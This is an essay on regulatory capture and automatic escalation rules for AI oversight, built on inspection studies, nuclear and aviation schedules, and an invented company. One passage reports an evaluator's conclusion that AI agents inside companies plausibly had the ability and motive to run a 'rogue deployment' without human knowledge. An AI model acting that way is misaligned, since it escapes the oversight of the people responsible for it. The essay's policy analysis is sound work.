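A group may also be too zealous. Its leaders may win more members by fighting a company than by settling with it. A study by Scholz of workplace safety in 34 American states found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that the study measured involvement by the number of complaints, and that bad enforcement may cause complaints. They also argued that excluding groups makes them zealous. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does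 better in the game by always demanding punishment, because it scores 5 points instead of 3 against a complying firm and 1 instead of 0 against an evader. A group with the regulator's information can limit its demands to firms that evade.

Another critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, holds that Ayres and Braithwaite underrated how subtly interest groups influence regulators, so their remedies would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare better. This objection is strongest when the third party has interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted such groups, suggesting that car rental firms might defend car quality rules well. By the same logic, banks and hospitals that buy AI services could press a regulator to act on a fault. But a halt to those services would also harm them most, so they might press for repairs and resist anything stronger.

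Confidentiality is a larger obstacle in AI than in workplace safety. A worker who reads an inspection report learns which machine lacks a guard, whereas someone who reads a full report on a jailbreak may learn how to repeat it. A regulator could limit the technical details to a few vetted representatives and give the wider group the severity grade, the deadline and the response. The group could then see that a critical fault had not been fixed without learning how to exploit it.

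### What happens when inspectors return

The best evidence on repeated contact comes from FDA inspections of medical device factories between 2000 and 2006. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether a factory's inspection grade predicted later recalls of its products, using 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 factories. The model estimated the recall hazard, the chance of a recall at any given moment, and controlled for factors such as a factory's number of products and recent recalls.

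Grades reliably predicted recalls after an investigator's first visit to a factory, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned. Whatever the grade, the recall hazard was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, both compared with the first. If a factory had a 10% chance of a recall in the period after a first visit, its chance would be about 12% after a second and 15% after a third. The third-visit estimates are the least certain because only 171 of the inspections were third visits.

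In the study's appendix, Ball, Siemsen and Shah found that the rise persisted when they compared each investigator only with himself or herself, so it did not come simply from careless investigators making more repeat visits. A factory's previous grade did not predict whether the same investigator would return, which makes it less likely that the agency was sending familiar investigators to its worst factories. The hazard rose with back-to-back visits, which made up 73% of repeat visits, but fell when an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the factory in between. Familiarity with a factory therefore seems to do no harm if someone else regularly inspects it too.

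Investigators were no more or less likely to give the worst grade, OAI, at factories they knew. Investigators doing firms favours would probably have given it less often. But because the recall risk was rising, a constant rate of bad grades also means that the grades did not reflect the increase. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), George Ball interpreted this as a risk of complacency. Siemsen suggested that familiarity let factories relax their standards. Neither explanation requires a firm to have lobbied anyone, so the study does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

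Recalls are a better measure than counts of violations because, as Ball explained in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, a fall in violations may reflect a better factory or a less attentive inspector. Recalls are still imperfect, since manufacturers usually start them themselves, and a firm on good terms with its investigator might be more willing to do so. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random, so other factors may explain part of the pattern.

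Restaurant inspections show a similar effect, although there was almost nothing to gain from capture. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) covers routine unannounced inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. After that, the count fell by only 0.7% to 1.9% with each further visit by the same inspector. A growing friendship would be expected to produce a steadier decline. But the increase in reported violations when a new inspector arrived was larger if the previous one had been visiting for longer.

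Jin and Lee attributed the difference partly to fresh eyes and partly to inspectors' varying strictness and priorities. A restaurant can learn what its usual inspector cares about and neglect the rest. They thought capture unlikely because only 1.6% of routine inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate office set the amount. The expected fine was therefore about $14 per inspection, which gave restaurants little reason to bribe an inspector.

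FDA drug investigators also differ in how likely they are to impose sanctions. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a 2007 draft by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, analysed more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 facilities by over 700 investigators. After allowing for differences between facilities, it found some investigators 30% more likely than the median to impose a sanction, and others 20% less likely. Training and recent experience explained part of the gap. A firm that receives an unusually mild inspection may simply have drawn a mild inspector, and an outsider who compared only two firms could easily mistake that for capture.

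Familiarity explains the findings of these studies better than capture does. Punishing corrupt officials would therefore do nothing about honest ones who have stopped noticing things. Capture could still be common and harmful. Inspectors are the easiest officials to study, but a firm with real influence would more likely use it on the managers who choose the sanction.

### Fees and future jobs

The FDA also depends on the industry for money. Drug companies have paid fees with their applications for approval since the 1990s, and industry fees now supply a little under half of the agency's budget. In return, the FDA commits to review deadlines, which it renegotiates with industry every five years. A company generally owes the fee regardless of the agency's decision, so it cannot withhold payment after a bad inspection. The industry's influence comes from negotiating the agency's commitments.

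The evidence on whether the fees drug companies pay the FDA have made drugs less safe is mixed. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs were more likely to have later safety problems if the FDA had approved them shortly before a deadline. FDA staff disputed the data. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety did not differ significantly before and after the fees began. Both studies concern approvals, so they are weak evidence of how strictly the agency grades factories. Without the fees, the agency would have fewer staff unless Congress made up the difference, and having too few inspectors also makes enforcement lenient.

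Officials may also go easy on a future employer. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found in 2016 that more than half of the cancer and blood-drug reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work or consult for drug companies, but they did not test whether those reviewers had been lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had, if anything, enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps because doing so showed their skill. The results may differ because companies value lenient examiners, while law firms want lawyers who win cases.

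Regulators gain knowledge when they hire from industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a revolving door between agency and industry makes both useful cooperation and harmful capture more likely. A ban on hiring from AI companies would therefore protect a regulator's independence partly by making it less competent. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have recently inspected does less harm to competence, though some good candidates will refuse jobs with this restriction.

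### Dependence in AI oversight

Concern about regulatory capture in AI began before there were many AI rules. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals. The interviews show which channels experts considered plausible but don't measure how much any of them changed a law.

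Companies and investors have since spent more openly. In August 2025, a group of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The final act was weaker than the bill the legislature passed. That change satisfies one part of Carpenter and Moss's test because it moved policy in a direction many developers preferred. To call it capture, a critic would also need to show that the original bill served the public better and that industry pressure caused the change.

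Enforcement is vulnerable to a shortage of expertise. The people who understand the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, and those companies can pay far more than a government. A regulator that cannot test a safeguard has to accept the developer's explanation of why it works. Officials may then come to share the company's view of which risks matter, even if no one has lobbied them.

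Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing expertise, but developers control their access. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from the company but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

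The terms that let Anthropic redact most of the key evidence also gave METR some protection. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns and why the company removed it, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

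METR's record is evidence against capture. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access again in August. Working with several companies also makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish METR's conclusion from that work, which was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" running without human knowledge.

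The arrangement still depends on the companies' consent. We see the reviews companies allowed, but not the ones they declined or the questions evaluators chose not to press. A law could remove much of this dependence by giving evaluators access through the regulator, as the European Commission can when it appoints independent experts. The developer could still ask to keep trade secrets out of the published report, but the regulator would see the full version.

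A more familiar problem is that AI developers could hire and pay their own auditors under the audit requirement that Illinois will introduce in 2028. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories to hire their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy all three changes, but repeating a safety audit is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again.

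*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But a developer that can choose its overseer has a reason to choose a lenient one. Carpenter and Moss describe banks changing their legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. The proposal would be safer if a developer could not change bodies while it had an open finding.

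### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating inspectors | Complacency and personal ties | Lost knowledge of the firm and few qualified replacements |
| Publishing findings | Hidden bargains | Attackers may learn from them, and firms may disclose less |
| Written reasons for leniency | Favours that nobody has to explain | Staff time, and a drift towards stock phrases |
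| Outside standing to sue | A regulator that refuses to act | Legal costs, leaks and suits by rivals |
| Automatic deadlines | Stalling by firms and inaction by officials | Hurried repairs and less room to reward cooperation |

Rotating inspectors has the best evidence. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from the association that published the device study, estimates that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is $8,000 per recall avoided, if inspectors' familiarity with firms really causes the recalls. But Pharma Manufacturing reported early results in which investigators who had recently done few drug inspections found fewer violations when they returned to drug work. A regulator should therefore rotate people between firms but keep them in the same speciality.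 Even this would be difficult for an AI agency with a dozen specialists, but it could have a different colleague lead every second inspection, since back-to-back visits by the same inspector were linked to more recalls.

Rotating inspectors does little to prevent the capture of managers, who usually choose the sanction. Publishing findings and requiring written reasons for each response can constrain managers too. The regulator can publish a finding's severity grade and the response at once, and withhold the technical details until the developer has repaired the fault. The delay lowers the risk from attackers, but developers may still report fewer problems if every report becomes public. Written reasons have fewer drawbacks, and officials can keep them confidential at first. To discourage stock phrases, the agency could require officials to state what evidence would have led to a stronger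 response, and have an outside reviewer read a random sample.

Giving outside parties standing to sue is the strongest protection against a regulator that has stopped acting, but also the most burdensome. Ayres and Braithwaite blamed much of the paralysis in American rule-making on groups suing agencies over their discretion. They preferred to give these groups a place in the negotiations, with lawsuits as a last resort so that others would take them seriously. A narrow version would allow a suit only when a critical finding remained uncorrected after its deadline and the regulator had given no written reason. This would exclude most suits by rivals and activists over matters of judgment, but also suits over findings that officials had graded too low.

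Officials need the least courage when deadlines are automatic, because enforcement escalates unless someone stops it. An official who wants to do a firm a favour has to intervene and leave a record. Officials still need to be able to grant extensions for difficult repairs, and firms will concentrate their lobbying there. Extensions therefore need a published reason, and the signature of someone who has not been negotiating with the firm, more than any other decision does.

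## An escalation procedure worked through one case

Automatic escalation needs written rules, and AI companies have so far written only part of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" in companies' safety frameworks, under which a company must respond in a set way when a model reaches a set level of capability. These commitments depend on what the model can do, not on how long a fault has stayed open. They can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer had committed to pausing development "when necessary" and, as a last resort, to taking a model off the market, but had not said precisely what would trigger either. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have more exact rules.

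### Written schedules in other fields

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses inspection findings and performance data to place each reactor in one of five columns, as set out in its manual *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). Inspectors grade each finding green, white, yellow or red, from very low to high safety significance. A white finding generally puts the reactor in the second column, one yellow finding puts it in the third, and several yellows or one red put it in the fourth. In each successive column, inspections widen and more senior officials get involved. The NRC orders plants in the fifth column to shut down.

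A reactor stays in its column until inspectors have confirmed that the operator dealt with the causes. The NRC can watch a reactor more closely for up to two years after it leaves the fourth column. A finding counts from the quarter in which inspectors told the operator about it, even if the final grade comes months later, and it continues to count during an appeal. Since May 2026, a white finding that the operator itself identified no longer moves the reactor out of the first column.

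The UK Civil Aviation Authority has a shorter schedule for firms that maintain aircraft. Under the CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, a firm has at most three months to correct a lesser, "level 2" finding, although the authority can extend this if it and the firm have agreed a plan. If the firm misses the deadline, the authority must raise the finding straight to level 1 and act immediately to limit or prohibit the firm's work.

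### The illustrative rules

The procedure below is an illustration. No regulator uses it, and its numbers are round so that the dates are easy to follow. It has five steps:

1. a private notice with a deadline;
2. a published warning;
3. a penalty for each day the fault stays open;
4. a restriction on the model's users or functions, and on the company's new releases;
5. a halt.

The severity of the finding, on the three-level scale described earlier, sets the first step and the deadline.

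| Severity | Deadline | First step | If the developer corrects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90 days | 1 | Step 2 on day 90, step 3 on day 180, then no further |
| Serious | 30 days | 2 | Step 3 on day 30, step 4 on day 60, step 5 on day 90 |
| Critical | 3 days | 4 | Step 5 on day 3 |

Minor findings stop at daily penalties because halting a product would usually cost its users more than a minor fault could. The other rules are:

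- **Clock.** The deadline runs from the day the regulator tells the developer about the finding. It stops when the developer submits evidence of a repair, which the regulator checks within ten days. If the repair does not work, the clock resumes as if it had never stopped.
- **Missed deadline.** The response moves up one step, and the developer gets a new deadline of the same length.
- **Containment.** A developer can meet a three-day deadline by containing the danger, for example by switching off the faulty function. It then has 30 days to make a permanent repair.
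- **Repeat.** If a repeat finding comes before the earlier correction or within 24 months after it, the regulator handles it as one level more severe. The recorded severity grade does not change. A repeated critical finding starts at step 5.
- **Concealment.** If the developer knowingly hid or falsified evidence, the response starts at step 4, whatever the severity. The developer has three days to hand over complete records before a halt.
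- **Correction.** Once the regulator has verified a repair, penalties stop and the response moves down. A halted model returns to restricted use, and a restricted one to full use. The file stays open for 24 months, and the regulator makes at least one unannounced check in that time.

### An invented developer

Northmere is an invented company that sells a coding agent. Inspectors find that users' reports of harm do not reach the staff who decide which incidents to disclose to the regulator. Nobody at Northmere is responsible for connecting a new product to the incident system. The inspectors grade the fault as minor because they confirm that automated monitoring caught the same cases.

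| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Inspectors report the fault | Step 1: private notice, due 30 May |
| 30 May 2027 | The promised repair is not ready | Step 2: published warning, due 28 August |
| 20 July 2027 | Northmere submits a repair | The clock stops |
| 28 July 2027 | The regulator verifies the repair | The warning ends; the file stays open until 28 July 2029 |
| 1 February 2028 | Inspectors find the same fault in the next model | Repeat, handled as serious. Step 2: published warning, due 2 March |

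In 2027 Northmere promised to make the connection part of every launch. The regulator could check that reports from the coding agent were arriving, but it could not yet check whether future launches would include the connection. The second finding is a repeat because the promised correction would have prevented it.

What happens next depends on Northmere.

| Northmere's conduct | Dates | Highest step |
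|---|---|---|
| Prompt correction | Submits a repair on 20 February; the regulator verifies it by 1 March | 2 |
| Delay | Daily penalty from 2 March, restriction from 1 April, halt on 1 May | 5 |
| Concealment | On 10 February inspectors learn that managers knew of the fault in November and deleted entries from the records they handed over. Restriction the same day, halt on 13 February without complete records | 4 or 5 |

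The penalties would probably worry Northmere less than the restriction. At the EU's maximum rate for products, 5% of average daily turnover, 30 days of penalties add up to a day and a half of turnover. But from 1 April, the company could not sign up new customers for the model or release another one, and a rival could use that time to catch up.

A halt is a reasonable response to this reporting fault because by 1 May Northmere has missed three deadlines for a repair that it managed in 51 days after its first missed deadline, and the regulator still can't rely on the company to tell it what harm the model is doing. The halt covers only the new model, so customers can go back to the older one, whose reporting works.

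If the regulator had filed findings under the model instead of the company, the February 2028 fault would have counted as a first minor finding. Its first deadline would have been 1 May, the day Northmere reaches a halt under the company file.

### The Halol dates under the same rules

Sun Pharma's factory at Halol is a harder test of the rules because its history is real. Applying the rules to that history requires a severity grade for the September 2014 findings. A grade of "serious" is lenient, since a factory that cannot keep injectable drugs free of contamination could kill patients.

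Under that grade, the FDA would have published a warning in September 2014, started daily penalties in October, restricted the factory in November and halted its exports to the United States in December. The FDA actually imposed its ban about eight years later, on 7 December 2022 (Eglovitch 2023, *FDA cites Sun Pharma with litany of GMP violations*). If officials had graded the faults critical, the FDA would have restricted the factory in the month of the inspection and halted its exports days later, unless Sun had stopped its injectables voluntarily.

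Thirty days is too short to rebuild a drug factory, so a reasonable regulator might have accepted Sun's plan and extended the deadline until it could inspect again. If the problems inspectors found in 2016 were repeats, they would have counted as critical under the rules, and the restriction and the halt would have come that year.

After a halt in 2014, every inspection would have been a test for reopening. The factory would have failed in 2016 and in February and August 2018, then passed in December 2018. That pass would have moved the response down one step, from a halt to restricted supply, and kept the case open until December 2020. Some of the vials that Sun recalled in January 2019 because of glass particles might never have reached American hospitals, depending on which drugs officials had allowed back first.

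Inspectors found new faults in injectables in June 2019. With the file still open, officials would have treated these as critical and halted exports again within days. If the December inspection had closed the file, the same faults would have counted as a first serious finding, and the halt would have come in September. The mistaken all-clear would therefore have delayed the halt by about three months. In fact, the factory kept its access to the American market for three and a half years after the June inspection, although Sun paused its sterile line for part of that time.

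The FDA was slow even at the end, issuing the import alert 212 days after its last inspection before the ban finished on 9 May 2022. The original version of the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-23-08* (2023) was dated 15 December 2022, eight days after the alert, so the agency restricted the factory before setting out its full reasons. The illustrative procedure uses the same order for critical findings.

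The replay benefits from hindsight and assumes the FDA had enough inspectors to keep to the timetable. Sun would also have behaved differently under these rules. It might have repaired the factory sooner, or decided that cheap generic drugs were not worth the trouble and stopped making some of them.

### Three hard cases

**A first finding with catastrophic potential.** In the earlier example, an evaluator finds that a cooperative developer's model reliably helps users cause mass deaths. The rules restrict the dangerous function on the first day, so the three-day deadline runs while the function is off. That works only if the developer can separate the function from the rest of the model. If it cannot, three days is too long to wait, and the procedure needs an extra rule that such a finding starts at step 5. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks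 in the United States, allows for something similar. A footnote in its manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), warns that gradual escalation may not suit urgent cases, such as a bank that may be about to fail.

The evaluator may also be wrong, so officials should be able to give a provisional grade, repeat the test during the three days, and lower the grade if the danger is smaller than first thought. In June 2026 this might have led officials to restrict Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for a few days while someone checked whether weaker models could do the same. Because the developer has done nothing wrong at this stage, the restriction should carry no penalty.

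**A product that hospitals depend on.** Suppose that 400 hospitals use Northmere's new model to check drug doses when the halt falls due on 1 May. Officials would face great pressure to make an exception, and the Halol case shows how badly they can handle one. ProPublica reported that after the alarming December 2019 inspection, the FDA's drug-shortage staff contacted Sun to make sure it would keep producing the cancer drug doxorubicin. The agency left the team that oversaw the factory's inspections out of several important discussions with the company. It later exempted doxorubicin from the import ban, along with vecuronium, the muscle relaxant that Sun had recalled because of glass.

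The NRC has a better procedure for exceptions. A regional office that wants to depart from the schedule must explain why in a memorandum, and the agency's top staff official must approve it. The NRC then publishes the memorandum, and staff consider whether the rule itself needs to change. An AI regulator could let the hospitals keep the model for 30 days at a time on the same terms, and require the inspectors who found the fault to comment on each extension. It could also give hospitals a month's notice of the halt when it imposes the restriction on 1 April, so that they could test a substitute first.

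Northmere might respond to the restriction by threatening to stop serving the country. The threat is weak for the new model, since users there would lose it a month later anyway, but it also covers everything else the company sells, including the older model, which has no open finding. If Northmere earns $500 million a year in profit there and the repair costs $5 million, it would be unlikely to leave just to avoid the repair, though it might leave to discourage other countries from copying the rules. A small country would have less bargaining power because Northmere would lose less profit by leaving.

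If the company leaves, the regulator's problem is solved only when the danger is to local users. An agent that breaks into computers can reach them from abroad, and a developer that published its model's weights as it left would make the regulator worse off. The regulator should therefore keep the finding open, so that a company that returns resumes at the step where it left, and share the finding with regulators elsewhere. Fixed rules help because an official who cannot waive a deadline cannot offer a waiver in exchange for a promise to stay. The company would have to lobby legislators instead, which is slower and more public.

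### Fixed rules or discretion

The NRC says it uses a schedule to make its actions "objective, predictable, and transparent". Predictability matters most when an operator disputes what its record means. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, the owner of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona dismissed early signs of decline as isolated events and statistical anomalies. The schedule required extra inspections anyway, and these found several more "isolated occurrences". As the reactors moved into worse columns, the owner replaced the plant's senior management. Under a purely discretionary system, officials might have accepted the owner's explanation for longer. This is a single case chosen by an advocacy group, but any AI developer could make the same excuse after a first incident.

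Deadlines also encourage gaming, and American nursing homes are a warning. The federal rule *§ 488.412 Action when there is no immediate jeopardy*, in the eCFR, lets a home that fails an inspection stay in the government's health programmes for at most six months without complying. The rule's text, as republished on CustomsMobile, also cuts off payment for new residents after three months. Another eCFR rule, *§ 488.414 Action when there is repeated substandard quality of care*, requires payment bans and state monitoring for a home found to provide substandard care at three inspections in a row.

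In practice these rules were less automatic than they look. In 2007 GAO reported that more than half of the payment bans on new residents gave homes three months to improve, instead of 15 days at most, which made the bans less likely to take effect. About 22% of the homes that met the criteria for immediate sanctions had no sanction on record. Officials rarely expelled a home, because residents might have had no other home nearby and moving could harm them. MDedge reported that half of the homes GAO studied cycled in and out of compliance between 2000 and 2006. GAO testified in 2007 that immediate sanctions appeared to have produced only temporary compliance in some homes that repeatedly broke the rules.

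A developer could exploit the illustrative rules in the same way. Northmere left its first fault open for 141 days and received only one published warning. A company could deliberately delay fixing every minor fault like this, provided that each had a different root cause. The regulator could close this loophole by starting a company's next minor finding at step 2 once it has missed two deadlines in 24 months, whatever the causes. Companies would then look for other loopholes, so the regulator should expect to revise the rules regularly.

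Fixed rules fit new kinds of fault poorly. The NRC allows exceptions partly for types of finding that its grading method did not anticipate, and AI will produce many more of these than nuclear power, which has decades of operating experience. The NRC's final step is not automatic either. Officials order a shutdown when they judge that they no longer have reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public. An AI regulator could make the first four steps automatic and require a named official either to sign a halt or to publish a reason for refusing.

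Discretion is most valuable before there is a finding. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied pollution inspections in India. The regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the study's experiment, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor. That is a good argument for letting officials choose where to look, but it is little evidence on whether they should also choose how to respond to what they find, where firms have the most to gain by lobbying. If the response follows automatically from the severity grade, firms will try to influence the grade instead, which is one more reason to record the grade before the developer replies.

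An agency can also drop its own written schedule whenever it wants. Until August 2026 the OCC's manual contained a presumption in favour of "increasingly severe" action against banks with persistent weaknesses, which could mean poor ratings for more than three years, failure to make corrections on time, or several enforcement actions within three years. The OCC (2026) then deleted the whole appendix that contained this presumption. It kept a general principle of escalation but reserved the right to take any lawful action at any time. The deletion did not affect deadlines set by statute. An undercapitalised bank still has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and one with almost no capital left generally faces receivership, in which the government takes it over, within 90 days.

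Banking law can be that strict because supervisors can calculate a bank's capital. AI has no comparable measure yet, so a legislature that wrote the severity criteria into statute would probably choose the wrong ones. It could safely legislate the duty to escalate, the maximum deadlines and the procedure for exceptions, and leave the criteria to rules that the regulator can revise.
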